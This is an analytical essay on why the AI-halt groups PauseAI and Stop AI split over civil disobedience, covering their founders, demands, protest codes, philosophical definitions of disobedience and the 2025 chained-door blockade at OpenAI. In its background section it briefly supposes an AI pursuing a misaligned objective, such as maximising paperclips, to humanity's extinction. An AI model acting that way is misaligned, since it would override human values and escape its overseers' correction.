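# The split between PauseAI and Stop AI over civil disobedience

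## PauseAI, Stop AI and how they parted

PauseAI and Stop AI are activist groups that want governments to halt the development of the most powerful artificial intelligence systems. PauseAI is an international network that began in the Netherlands in 2023 and campaigns for a pause by lawful means. Stop AI began in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2024. It seeks a permanent ban and practises civil disobedience, which is public, conscientious and nonviolent lawbreaking intended to change a law, policy or practice. Its best-known founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, were both associated with PauseAI first. They wanted to block the doors of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and PauseAI's leaders refused.

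### What the halt movement fears

Both groups belong to the halt movement, which wants development of the most powerful AI systems to stop, temporarily or permanently. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI about as capable as a human at most cognitive tasks, which is roughly how Morgan (2026) defines it in a report on Stop AI for the magazine UnHerd. Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every intellectual task. Many in the movement expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI, because a system that does AI research better than the best human researchers could improve its own design.

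The usual argument for why this might end in human extinction is that engineers build a system to pursue an objective, the objective turns out not to match what people value, and by then the system is more capable than anyone who would like to correct it. Morgan illustrates this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a powerful AI whose only instruction is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which does so even if that means eliminating humanity. The AI need not be malicious or conscious for this to happen. Other people in the movement worry more about deliberate misuse, or about mass unemployment and the loss of purpose it might bring. That last worry mattered a good deal to Kirchner.

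Some people outside the activist movement share these fears. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies the halt movement pickets. Two months earlier the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had issued an open letter calling on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree to pause (Fortune, 2023). No such pause followed, but the calls continued. In October 2025 Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025)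 covered a new one from scientists, policymakers and actors, who wanted to hold off on superintelligence until someone could show that it was safe and controllable.

Incrementalists share much of this worry but do not demand a halt. They pursue AI safety through gradual regulation, research and work inside governments or companies. Morgan calls this the traditional approach in the field and adds that incrementalists were cautious about campaigning because they wanted to be taken seriously. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American counterpart, came from that community. In *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an early 2024 interview with The Inside View, she gave a fairly sympathetic account of its history. For years, she said, politicians would have thought anyone who told them about AI risk was crazy, so people who cared about the problem tried to solve it technically or to influence whoever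 was building the systems. She complained that the reasons for this approach no longer held, because the public had begun to follow the subject after ChatGPT. Ordinary people, she said, could not understand why those who called the technology dangerous were so close to the companies making it.

### PauseAI and its separate bodies

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. According to Goldman's (2026) Fortune article, *Pause AI and Stop AI*, he took the name from the Future of Life Institute's letter, and the group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Protests had taken place in thirteen countries by May 2024, when Gordon (2024) reported on the campaign for TIME in *Why Protesters Are Demanding Pause on AI Development*, though most were small.

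Several bodies use the name PauseAI. PauseAI Global is the international coordinating group. Meindertsma led it at first, but by February 2026 Morgan was describing Maxime Fournes as PauseAI's chief executive. PauseAI UK, led by the AI safety researcher Joseph Miller, started as a division of PauseAI Global and later became one of several national chapters in a federation. PauseAI US, led by Elmore, is a separate organisation. Elmore has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and worked on wild animal welfare at a think tank before she began campaigning for a pause in 2023. She told The Inside View that she decided to set up an American body after polls showed wide public support for regulating AI and her colleagues in AI safety were less keen to act on it than she had expected.

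PauseAI Global and PauseAI US have not grown closer. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a fundraising post by PauseAI, notes that PauseAI US has different leadership and a different approach. A reader objected in the comments that, without a name change, the public would still credit or blame each group for what the other did. By September 2026, a post titled *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* had appeared on the forum LessWrong. Nearly everything on record about the quarrel with Kirchner and Reichstadter comes from Elmore or PauseAI US, so it does not necessarily represent the view of the whole network.

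PauseAI has had little money by the standards of the AI industry, or even of AI safety. It said in its fundraising post that its resources since 2023 totalled $600,000, and Goldman names the Future of Life Institute as its largest funder. PauseAI UK has put its costs at around £100,000 a year. PauseAI Global covered these in full at first, but committed to covering them only until the middle of 2026.

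The money pays for conventional campaigning. Elmore's first protest brought 25 people to Meta's building in San Francisco to object to the company letting anyone download its language models. Her second was one of seven around the world timed for the British government's AI safety summit in late 2023. In February 2026 PauseAI co-organised a march of about 300 people through London, and it describes the march as the largest AI safety protest to that date. Transformer's report from the march, *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, describes PauseAI's leaders speaking about existential risk while other speakers raised different complaints. One of them, a lecturer who had won a class action against Apple, hardly mentioned AI. The groups also lobby. In August 2025 PauseAI UK published an open letter, signed by more than 60 British politicians, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments.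 PauseAI held a conference at the European Parliament in early 2026, and that April PauseAI US demonstrated on Capitol Hill and met members of Congress.

### No AGI and the protest of 12 February 2024

Before Stop AI existed, Kirchner campaigned under the name "No AGI". It is unclear how much of an organisation this was, and it may have been little more than Kirchner and the people who came to the protests. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes it as an informal social media hashtag that Stop AI grew out of, whereas VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI* calls it a political group and Kirchner its head. PauseAI US later recalled that he ran social media accounts and organised protests under the name.

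On Monday 12 February 2024, No AGI and PauseAI protested together outside OpenAI's offices in San Francisco over a change in the company's usage policy. They chose late afternoon to catch employees on their way home. According to PauseAI's page for the event (PauseAI, 2024), on 10 January OpenAI had deleted, without announcement, language that ruled out military uses of its models, and news of its work for the Pentagon followed a week later. The protesters demanded that OpenAI end that relationship and take no military clients. Elmore had admitted in an earlier interview with The Inside View that the Pentagon was mainly a way to get press coverage and that she was really picketing OpenAI because it was the leading developer. VentureBeat counted dozens of protesters, who pleaded with OpenAI's engineers to stop working on advanced systems.

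Kirchner and Elmore gave VentureBeat different answers about what they wanted. Elmore asked for "a global, indefinite pause on frontier development of AGI until it's safe". Kirchner thought that nobody should build AGI at all, and suggested research on whole brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into software, to keep human thought at the forefront of intelligence. He talked less about extinction than about what he called the psychological threat, that people would lose their work and much of the meaning they draw from it if AGI did everything for them. PauseAI included a paragraph on this idea on its event page and credited it to "protest co-organizer Sam Kirchner of No AGI". The two groups therefore protested together in February 2024 knowing that one wanted a pause and the other wanted AGI never to be built.

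### The refusal and the founding of Stop AI

Reichstadter, whom VentureBeat's report does not mention, came to AI from other causes. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, an article hostile to the whole movement, reports that he worked as a jeweller for twenty years, has a degree in physics and mathematics, and was an activist on climate change and abortion rights. In April 2022 he went on hunger strike for two weeks outside the Miami-Dade County mayor's offices over climate policy. That June he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington, D.C., to protest against the Supreme Court's decision to overturn Roe v. Wade, and recorded a video there telling viewers that "civil resistance works".

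Morgan, who went hiking with Reichstadter and heard his story from him, writes that Reichstadter met Kirchner through PauseAI and that the two bonded over using civil resistance and direct action against the development of superintelligence. Direct action, which can be lawful, means acting on the target itself, for instance by blocking a door, instead of asking an authority to act. Reichstadter then came to San Francisco in 2024. Techdirt reports that he moved from Florida specifically to organise civil disobedience against AGI. By either account, he had already chosen his method when he arrived, and PauseAI can hardly have driven him to it.

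PauseAI US said in a November 2025 statement that its leadership "did not allow" the two men to carry out illegal direct actions, such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors and obstructing people on their way out, and that they founded Stop AI for this reason. No published account dates the refusal, but it probably happened in the spring or summer of 2024. PauseAI US was still working with Kirchner in February of that year and says it has never worked with Stop AI, which was announcing a sit-in at OpenAI's gate by October.

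In an undated document called its *Proposal*, Stop AI asks governments to shut down all work on general-purpose AI models, destroy the existing ones and permanently ban their development. It counts any model at or above the level of GPT-4 as general-purpose. Governments would first outlaw any neural network trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), which is about what Stop AI estimates GPT-4 needed, and then lower the limit to 10¹². The lower limit seems to rest on a confusion, because the *Proposal* justifies it by comparison with the speed of IBM's Watson computer, in operations per second, while a training limit counts total operations. An ordinary laptop can perform 10¹² operations in seconds, and a literal cap at that level would forbid almost every neural network in use. The *Proposal* also calls for a ban on all AI-generated text, images, audio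 and video, and for a federal agency whose members must believe that controlling a superintelligence is impossible.

PauseAI asks for much less than Stop AI. It says in its FAQ that it wants to stop only the largest general-purpose systems. It describes most of its members as techno-optimists.

Sources differ slightly on who founded Stop AI. Goldman and Transformer name Kirchner and Reichstadter, while Stop AI (2025) listed a third co-founder, Derek Allen, in a July 2025 press release. Reichstadter left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, by Morgan's account, though Stop AI later said that it had removed him. The group expelled Kirchner that November after he allegedly assaulted a fellow member. By April 2026 Stop AI had five co-leaders, and its organisers had begun to talk about surveillance, autonomous weapons and job losses as well as extinction.

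### "I kicked them out"

Elmore told Goldman in April 2026, "I kicked them out," referring to Stop AI's founders. Goldman reports that Elmore attributed the split to a disagreement over tactics, with the founders pushing for civil disobedience that would break the law. Goldman herself writes that both men had "previously been involved in Pause AI".

The statement that PauseAI US had issued five months earlier does not mention anyone being kicked out. In it, PauseAI US calls Stop AI "a completely separate organization" and says that it "collaborated with Kirchner/No AGI" on the February protest. It stresses that it was the main organiser and that its own standards of lawfulness applied on the day. PauseAI US seems to treat Kirchner as the head of another group, yet it also says that PauseAI's leaders did not allow the two men to chain themselves to a door, which is an odd way to describe dealings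 with outsiders.

Stop AI's founders left no comparable account from 2024. The closest is a remark by Kirchner in a Stop AI press release from that year, which WIRED quoted in November 2025 without naming him. He said that PauseAI might look radical to "AI people and techies" but not to the general public, and that neither would "stopping AGI development altogether". He expressed no grievance against PauseAI, treating its milder demand as respectable and claiming the same for his own. Reichstadter's recollections, as Morgan relays them, are similar in tone. The founders met in a group that did not permit what they wanted to do, so they started one that allowed it.

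Documents from the time suggest that Kirchner was a collaborator rather than a member of PauseAI. VentureBeat and PauseAI's own event page both present him in February 2024 as the representative of No AGI, and neither VentureBeat nor PauseAI had any reason then to exaggerate the distance. He may also have been a PauseAI volunteer, since someone could be both in a network that does much of its coordinating on a public chat server. There are no documents from the time about Reichstadter's role, only later reports that he was "involved" and that he met Kirchner there. Elmore's phrase "kicked out" could describe expelling two committed volunteers or removing two people from an organising chat.

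PauseAI US gave both accounts under pressure. Its statement came out just after OpenAI had told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors because of an alleged threat by Kirchner, and an organisation in that position would naturally describe him as part of another group. Elmore spoke to Goldman days after an attempt to firebomb Sam Altman's house, when reporters were asking whether groups like hers attracted dangerous people, and it helped to be able to say that her group had thrown out the lawbreakers. I see no reason to think either account is false, but both describe the same event from the same side, so the later one should not count as independent confirmation of the earlier.

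### Tactics or demand

PauseAI and Stop AI disagree on whether campaigners may break the law, and on whether AI development should stop until it is safe or stop for good. Press coverage tends to treat these two disagreements as one.

The two groups make different demands because they disagree about whether the safety problem can be solved. Stop AI argues in its *Proposal* that nobody should build an AGI, because no experiment could ever prove that it will stay safe forever. If that is right, a pause makes no sense, because the proof it waits for will never come. PauseAI leaves open the possibility that researchers will solve the problem, and Transformer quotes its demand as a "temporary pause on the training of the most powerful general AI systems".

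In Elmore's case, though, the gap was narrower than the names suggest. She has always meant an indefinite pause. She told The Inside View that she had asked the blogger Scott Alexander to put her under "stop" when he sorted the positions in a debate on the subject, because of how he had defined his categories. She also said the case for stopping altogether would be clearer if fifty years of pause brought no progress on safety. Someone who wants a pause of unknown length, possibly for ever, and someone who wants a ban can work together for a long time before the difference matters.

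I am fairly confident that PauseAI and Stop AI split over tactics. The best evidence is that their disagreement over lawbreaking ended their cooperation, while their disagreement over the demand did not prevent a joint protest. The disagreement over the demand was public in February 2024, in adjacent quotations in the same article. PauseAI US gave lawbreaking as the reason for the break in 2025, and Elmore did so again in 2026. Morgan's account, which draws on Reichstadter and was not written to defend PauseAI, also centres on lawbreaking.

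The demand may still have contributed indirectly. Someone who believes that AGI could arrive within a year and that no version of it can be safe has little reason to fear arrest, and the *Proposal* makes this connection when it says that criminal records will not matter "if we're all dead". But Elmore was also worried about the danger, and she still ruled out breaking the law. The demand later became more important as a mark of Stop AI's identity. In November 2025, in the middle of an emergency, Stop AI ended its public statement about Kirchner with the promise "We will NEVER pause", a clear dig at PauseAI's name.

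### Whether PauseAI's position hardened

PauseAI US now presents its lawfulness as a matter of principle. Early in 2024, Elmore made it sound more provisional. She told The Inside View that her line for PauseAI was "no disruptions" and that she would hold to it "for now", but she did not think disruptions were always bad. PauseAI was among the first groups in the field, and she wanted its conduct to be unimpeachable. She also thought the public needed somebody it could trust not to be pulling a stunt.

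She even saw room for a more provocative group alongside PauseAI, with PETA, the animal rights organisation known for deliberately outrageous publicity, as her model. People used to tell her that her vegetarianism was fine as long as she wasn't PETA, and she had come to think that their views on how animals may be treated were shifting without their noticing. She could imagine an organisation "further than Pause AI" doing something similar for AI. She ruled out violence, and a stunt can be legal, so she was not endorsing tactics like chaining doors. Still, within months two people she knew had set up a group that went further than PauseAI, and she wanted nothing to do with it.

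By November 2025 the tone was no longer provisional. PauseAI US described nonviolence and obedience to the law as core values of its mission, which volunteers must sign an agreement to uphold, and in April 2026 Elmore spoke to Goldman of "democratic change through democratic means". She had already excluded disruption from PauseAI's own protests before the February 2024 protest, so the rule was the same, but the justification had changed. In 2024 lawfulness was the right role for one group among several that might usefully exist, and by the end of 2025 it was part of what PauseAI US said it stood for. Some of that change surely reflects the occasion, since a statement about a threat to people's lives is an unlikely place to discuss the uses of outrage.

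## Lawful protest, civil disobedience and violence

PauseAI and Stop AI both call themselves nonviolent, and both have condemned people who threatened or attacked AI companies. They disagree about protests in which people break the law without injuring anyone. Philosophers have long debated such protests, and their distinctions help clarify what each group allows and how well the term "civil disobedience" fits Stop AI's blockades.

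### Rawls and King

The usual definition of civil disobedience comes from John Rawls, the American political philosopher who wrote *A Theory of Justice*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*. Rawls defined it as public, nonviolent and conscientious lawbreaking meant to change a law or government policy. "Conscientious" means roughly that protesters act on a sincere moral or political conviction, which may be mistaken. "Public" means that they act openly, do not hide who they are, warn the authorities beforehand and take responsibility afterwards. Rawls saw civil disobedience as a kind of speech that appeals to the majority's sense of justice, and he excluded violence as incompatible with such an appeal. His protesters also accept the legal consequences to show "fidelity to law", or respect for the legal system as a whole, while breaking one of its rules.

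Martin Luther King Jr. wrote his "Letter from Birmingham Jail" in April 1963, years before Rawls's book. EBSCO's *Civil disobedience* describes it as a reply to eight white Alabama clergymen who wanted negotiation instead of mass protests against segregation. King sounds much like Rawls on how people should disobey. He wrote that anyone who breaks an unjust law should do it openly and lovingly and accept the penalty, and that doing so shows the highest respect for law.

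But King was more open than Rawls about using pressure. He told the clergymen that he wanted negotiation too, and that direct action would bring it about by creating a situation "so crisis packed that it will inevitably open the door to negotiation". He later wrote that appeals to conscience were not enough without disruption and some "constructive coercive power". Rawls described protesters as appealing to the majority, and King thought they should also make themselves hard to ignore. Chaining a door shut is therefore easier to defend on King's account, because it puts pressure on people as well as appealing to them.

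### Later definitions

Many later philosophers have found Rawls's definition of civil disobedience too narrow. Kimberley Brownlee keeps his idea that it is communication but drops several of his other conditions. She allows protesters to act in secret if they own up later, and she does not require nonviolence in every case. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists her among those who think that civil disobedients may only try to persuade, not coerce, which excludes confrontational tactics.

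Brownlee (2023) also gives weight to personal risk. In *Expert Report for R. v. Breen*, she discussed an excuse, based on deep conviction, that the lawyer Jeremy Horder had applied to some conscientious objectors. She argued that it suits certain nonviolent climate activists even better, because they are willing to be seen and to bear the risks of their convictions. Stop AI's members, who sat down in front of a locked door and were still there when the police came, would fit that description well.

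Candice Delmas keeps "civil" closer to its ordinary meaning and argues that some disobedience can be justified without being civil. She defines uncivil disobedience as principled lawbreaking that is covert, violent, evasive or offensive, such as leaking secrets, sabotage or rioting. In *A Duty to Resist*, Delmas (2018) gives the Freedom Riders as an example of civil disobedience. They rode buses through the American South in 1961 in racially mixed groups, breaking local segregation rules peacefully and openly. Robin Celikates instead widens "civil" to cover massive disruption, the destruction of property and restrained force in self-defence, excluding only paramilitary confrontation.

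A dispute about whether Stop AI's blockades were civil disobedience can therefore be partly about what the term means. Celikates could include them without hesitation, whereas Rawls would have had some doubts, and either answer would leave open whether the blockades were right.

### Direct and indirect disobedience

Rosa Parks broke the law she opposed when she refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus in Montgomery. Philosophers call this direct disobedience. In indirect disobedience, people break a law they do not object to in order to draw attention to their cause. Suber (1999), in *Civil Disobedience*, gives trespass and traffic laws as typical examples.

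Stop AI has little choice but to use indirect disobedience, because there is no law requiring anyone to build AGI that it could break. Most philosophers think indirect disobedience is acceptable because direct disobedience is sometimes impossible. One of the Encyclopedia's examples is Black Lives Matter activists, who cannot directly disobey police brutality.

Supporters of Stop AI sometimes blur the difference between breaking a law because it is unjust and breaking a law to protest against something else. In NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*, the AI safety researcher David Krueger suggests that Wynd Kaufmyn, a Stop AI organiser, could become "the Rosa Parks of AI risk". A San Francisco jury convicted Kaufmyn in June 2026 for her part in a blockade at OpenAI. The comparison is fair if Krueger meant that she was the first person to go to jail for this cause, but it does not describe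 what she did, because she did not object to trespass law itself.

"Direct action" is different from direct disobedience. A blockade of OpenAI is direct action because it acts on the company itself, but it is indirect disobedience because it breaks a law that the protesters do not oppose. Most boycotts are direct action and involve no disobedience.

### Sabotage, coercion and violence

Narrowly defined, violence is physical force that injures people or is likely to. The attempted firebombing of Sam Altman's home in April 2026 was violent by any definition. There is less agreement about property damage. Many scholars and most officials count it as violence, partly because they expect it to lead to attacks on people. Delmas treats it as a third category, neither violent nor nonviolent. Others accept minor damage that is closely tied to the message, such as pacifists hammering on the nose cones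 of warheads.

Sabotage usually also aims to stop something from working, whether or not anyone is persuaded. Activists who drive spikes into trees, for example, mainly want to prevent the felling. Stop AI's chain was a milder version of this, since it closed a door for a while. It was not sabotage in the usual sense, because it disabled no equipment and the police could remove it with a cutter.

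The chain was coercive, however. Coercion means interfering with people's choices to make them do something they otherwise would not. It need not be violent or illegal. The philosopher Joseph Raz pointed out that a lawful strike by ambulance workers may do more harm than a minor act of vandalism. Words can also do harm, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats aggressive confrontations designed to humiliate an opponent as incompatible with nonviolence. This stricter idea of nonviolence matters when comparing the two groups' rules.

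### What each group has put in writing

PauseAI US has the most detailed rules on conduct at protests. Its volunteers sign an agreement, and it said in its November 2025 statement that it consults the authorities and any security staff at the site when planning protests. Organisers check signs beforehand and reject those with words or images, such as blood, that someone might read as hinting at violence. They do not allow threatening hyperbole, even when it is obviously figurative. One volunteer makes sure the protest does not obstruct the pavement. Elmore also told Goldman that her organisation vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messaging.

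PauseAI Global publishes its own pledge for protesters, the *Protesters Code of Conduct*. In it, protesters renounce physical and verbal aggression, offensive language and attempts to provoke others. They accept responsibility for complying with local, regional and national law, and promise to report anyone who breaks the code. They also promise to follow police instructions, but only "as long as they do not conflict with my rights or safety". That exception could matter because police can make a lawful protest unlawful by ordering the crowd to disperse. PauseAI US mentions no such exception in its statement.

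PauseAI also has a *Code of Conduct* that covers its whole community, including its online forums. It bans threats, intimidation and singling people out for ridicule, with penalties ranging from an informal conversation to a permanent ban and referral to the authorities. A March 2026 charter gives chapters in PauseAI's federation considerable local autonomy but requires them to uphold these standards consistently (PauseAI Global, 2026).

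The reasons PauseAI Global gives are largely practical. Its protesters' code calls violence the quickest way to undermine the group's message. On its values page, PauseAI tells members they must be "extra careful to not look crazy", because people often already dismiss their concerns as crazy.

Stop AI wrote in its *Proposal*, "We will never turn violent," and promised to condemn anyone who did. It also gives a practical reason, citing research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth and claiming that nonviolent campaigns succeed about twice as often as violent ones. In November 2025 it put the commitment in more moral terms, saying that it wished no harm on anyone, including the people developing superintelligence. It has also applied the rule to speech on its public forum. Stop AI told the press that Daniel Moreno-Gama, the man accused of the attack on Altman's home, had once asked there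 whether talking about violence would get him banned and was firmly told yes.

The *Proposal* contains no promise to obey the law. It lists roadblocks and barricades at company entrances among Stop AI's tactics. It says the group will do everything possible "short of violence", but does not say whether insults count as violence. The two groups' written rules on physical attacks are therefore almost the same. They differ on lawbreaking, as both groups would agree, and on how protesters may speak to their opponents, which has had less attention.

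### Six test cases

Most of the protests at issue can be classified by whether they break a law and whom they coerce. A protest's legality does not always indicate whom it coerces.

| Act | Does it break a law? | Whom does it coerce? | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rally on the pavement | No, if it leaves room to pass | Nobody | Lawful protest |
| Sit-in on a private forecourt, with the door clear | Yes, trespass | Hardly anyone | Civil disobedience |
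| Chained door | Yes | People who want to use the door | Civil disobedience for King, doubtful for Rawls |
| Shouting down a talk | Depends on the venue and local law | Speaker and audience | Uncivil protest, lawful or not |
| Hunger strike on the pavement outside an office | Usually not | Nobody physically | Lawful protest, though some call it violence to oneself |
| Breaching a stay-away order | Yes | Nobody, unless the person also blocks something | Disobedience to a court |

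Stop AI holds ordinary rallies as well as blockades. In July 2025 it announced a two-hour peaceful protest in front of OpenAI's office, which PauseAI's rules would also have allowed.

The legal difference between a rally and a sit-in can be tiny. CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026) reports that officers at the February 2025 blockade told the protesters they were on private property and could continue on a public pavement a few feet away. Without the chain, moving there would have made the protest lawful and changed almost nothing for the people inside. PauseAI's leaders would still have insisted on the move, because their rule is about legality.

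The chain also kept employees and visitors from using the entrance. PauseAI US had specifically objected to stopping people from getting out. Doing so restricts their liberty and could also endanger them in an evacuation, depending on what other exits the building has.

A blockade can coerce people with a much weaker connection to the cause. ABC7 San Francisco's *Golden Gate Bridge protesters found guilty on lesser charges* (2026) reports on seven pro-Palestinian demonstrators who stopped traffic on the bridge in 2024 over American aid to Israel. A San Francisco jury convicted them of false imprisonment in July 2026, a few weeks after Kaufmyn's trial. Drivers on a bridge have no special influence over foreign policy, but many of the people who use OpenAI's front door help build the systems Stop AI wants to ban. Stop AI therefore chose its target more selectively, though receptionists and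 delivery drivers use that door too.

Legality alone is not enough to sort these cases, as when a protester shouts at a speaker. Transformer reports that in February 2025 a Stop AI protester jumped on stage at a conference of the effective altruism movement, which funds much AI safety work. The speaker chaired a trust that oversees Anthropic. The protester called the speaker a murderer and then insulted the audience. This may or may not have been an offence, but it breached PauseAI Global's protest code, which rules out verbal aggression, and it may not have met the stricter definition of nonviolence either.

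Reichstadter's hunger strike outside Anthropic in September 2025 was much gentler towards other people. He was one of three people who fasted outside AI companies' offices that month. A fast on a public pavement obstructs nobody, but it may still put severe moral pressure on a company. Gandhi considered hunger strikes coercive and violent, but he thought fasts that seek to persuade could be nonviolent. Which kind a particular fast is depends a good deal on what the person demands in return for eating.

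A stay-away order can make it a crime for one person to stand where anyone else may stand. Kaufmyn's sentence included an order to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, and her lawyer said they would challenge it. Reichstadter went to jail in December 2025 for allegedly breaching an earlier order of this kind. Breaching an order may be direct disobedience, since the protester may well think the order itself unjust. It is also harder to reconcile with fidelity to law than ordinary trespass, because a judge has told that particular person to stay away. But King marched in Birmingham in defiance of a court injunction, so defying a judge does not by itself put a protest outside the tradition of civil disobedience.

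### Where the blockades strain Rawls's definition

Stop AI's blockades easily meet several of Rawls's conditions. The protesters acted openly, showed their faces and waited for arrest, and Stop AI announced its October 2024 sit-in beforehand. Few people doubt that the protesters were sincere.

One difficulty is that Stop AI's protesters blocked a company, while Rawls had in mind people who want to change what a government does. This matters less because Stop AI addresses the demands in its *Proposal* to governments and says that its protests are meant to raise public awareness. Some later definitions avoid the problem altogether. *Civil Disobedience and Conscientious Objection*, for example, includes protests against "governmental or nongovernmental practices". The civil rights movement's lunch-counter sit-ins also took place in private businesses. Still, blocking a company to press a demand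 that a government can grant is awkward for a protest that depends on people understanding it. Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF in 2026 that Stop AI was turning towards City Hall, because legislators were "the ones that need to stop those companies".

Rawls accepted indirect disobedience, so it also matters little on his account that the protesters had no objection to trespass law. Their case fits King's letter less well. King had no objection to a city requiring permits for parades, but he thought the rule became unjust when officials used it to preserve segregation and deny people peaceful protest. That is hard to say of trespass law at OpenAI, when the police were offering the protesters a public pavement just beside it.

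How civil disobedients should respond to prosecution is more contested. Kaufmyn contested her guilt before a jury, defending the blockade as necessary. The most demanding version of Rawls's condition requires civil disobedients to plead guilty, offer no defence and not complain about the sentence. Delmas thinks they need only submit to arrest and prosecution. Piero Moraro goes further and recommends pleading not guilty, because protesters can then deny that they committed a public wrong and explain why. Kaufmyn stood trial and surrendered to serve her sentence, which satisfies Delmas's test and most of what people ordinarily mean by accepting the consequences.

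The condition about other people's freedom is the hardest for Stop AI to meet. Rawls wrote that "any interference with the civil liberties of others" tends to obscure the character of civil disobedience, and a locked door interferes with people who want to go in or out. Because he wrote only "tends to", a short, mostly symbolic obstruction might still count as civil disobedience. But Stop AI also argues in its *Proposal* that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI development by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres, a plan that does not depend on persuading anyone.

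The *Proposal* is also hard to reconcile with fidelity to law, because it calls the American government tyrannical for failing to protect people from AI, although it adds that Stop AI would prefer friendly relations with governments. Rawls's protesters generally respect the system they disobey. King's account better fits people who want to apply pressure, but he meant the pressure to lead to negotiation. In its July 2025 press release, Stop AI demanded that OpenAI shut down, which would leave the company very little to negotiate about.

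## The blockades, the arrests and the prosecution

Stop AI blocked OpenAI's premises in San Francisco at least four times between September 2024 and February 2025, and each blockade led to criminal charges. The defendants were Reichstadter, Kirchner and Kaufmyn. Only Kaufmyn is reported to have stood trial, and only for the last blockade, which took place on a day when the offices were closed.

### The blockades of 2024

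The fullest list of the early blockades is on Stop AI's event page inviting supporters to its founders' trial. It lists charges against Kirchner and Reichstadter for blocking the road in front of OpenAI's building at 1515 Third Street on 12 September 2024, and for blocking the entrance to another OpenAI office, at 575 Florida Street, on 24 September and 21 October. All three were working days. Stop AI had little reason to invent charges against its own founders, so the dates are probably right. But it did not give arrest figures or describe what the police did, so it is unclear whether officers offered the protesters somewhere else to stand, as they did the following February.

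Stop AI had publicised the October blockade as a peaceful sit-in at the gate, starting at noon. It expected the police to arrest its members, who would return to the gate after each release until a court held them in custody to await trial. Both men were outside OpenAI again in February, so any pretrial detention was brief.

The group that made this plan was very small. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that most of its members had once lived together in a house in West Oakland. Reichstadter had left two teenage children in Miami to join the campaign. Kirchner, a former electrical engineering technician and neuroscience student, had moved from Seattle. Kaufmyn, the only local of the three and by far the oldest, had taught at City College of San Francisco for more than forty years.

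Reichstadter later told KQED that the group had blocked OpenAI's doors "from October to February". This period leaves out September and may include blockades that never led to charges. At least one protest that winter was lawful. Stop AI advertised a demonstration on Third Street for 10 January 2025, four days after the founders' first trial date. It said participants would not block a road or an entrance and would "just plan to hold signs".

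### The chained door on 22 February 2025

Stop AI advertised its protest on Saturday 22 February as "a legal protest" from two until four in the afternoon. The theme was Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who had accused the company of breaking copyright law and who died in November 2024. Stop AI described his death as a killing, although the county's medical examiner ruled it a suicide. Fox LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reports that the group also said beforehand that at least six people would risk arrest by sitting down in front of the doors. Perhaps Stop AI meant that only the rally would be legal, but someone who had read only the event page would not have expected a blockade.

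About 35 people came, according to the Golden Gate Xpress, San Francisco State University's student newspaper. KQED had a reporter there. Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that the group would lock the doors, and invited everyone who objected to OpenAI's work to join "this act of civil disobedience". Reichstadter made a short speech, put a steel chain through the handles of the front door and locked it. Then he and several others, including Kaufmyn, sat down in front of it.

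OpenAI called 911 and asked the police to remove them. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's press release summarising the trial evidence, *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026), the protesters refused the officers' offer to let them carry on from the public pavement, and the police cited them and had the chain cut off the door.

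Fox LA, relying on the San Francisco Chronicle, reports that police arrested three people for trespassing. Transformer also reports three arrests, including Reichstadter's. The District Attorney's statement that the protesters were "cited" probably does not conflict with this, because California police commonly release people arrested for misdemeanours with a citation, a written notice to appear in court. Kaufmyn was evidently another of the three. KQED names only her and Reichstadter among those detained, so the third could have been Kirchner. Stop AI had said that six people would risk arrest.

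The offices were closed that Saturday, so the chain probably kept few people, if any, from getting in or out, and it could not have delayed much research. Someone at OpenAI, presumably a security guard, did notice it. Kirchner said through his bullhorn that the protesters would "try to prevent them from building that AGI system", but the choice of day suggests that they mainly wanted attention. Reichstadter later said that the blockades had received attention "around the world".

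Some later coverage makes the blockade sound more physical than it was. In *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, a report for the San Francisco radio station KALW, Levy writes that three members chained themselves to OpenAI's doors to stop employees from going to work. If Levy means the 22 February blockade, this is wrong, because the chain fastened the door handles together and wasn't attached to anyone, and there were hardly any employees to stop. Levy may mean one of the 2024 blockades, since the report, from November 2025, places the event "last year".

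### The four charges

The four offences of which the jury convicted Kaufmyn come from the California Penal Code. All are misdemeanours.

| Section | What it forbids |
|---|---|
| 602.1(a) | Intentionally interfering with a business open to the public, by obstructing or intimidating its staff or customers, and refusing to leave when the owner or the police ask |
| 602(k) | Entering land in order to damage property or with the intention of interfering with a lawful business there |
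| 407 | Gathering with at least one other person to do something unlawful, or to do something lawful in a violent, boisterous or tumultuous way |
| 409 | Staying at the scene of a riot or unlawful assembly after a lawful warning to disperse |

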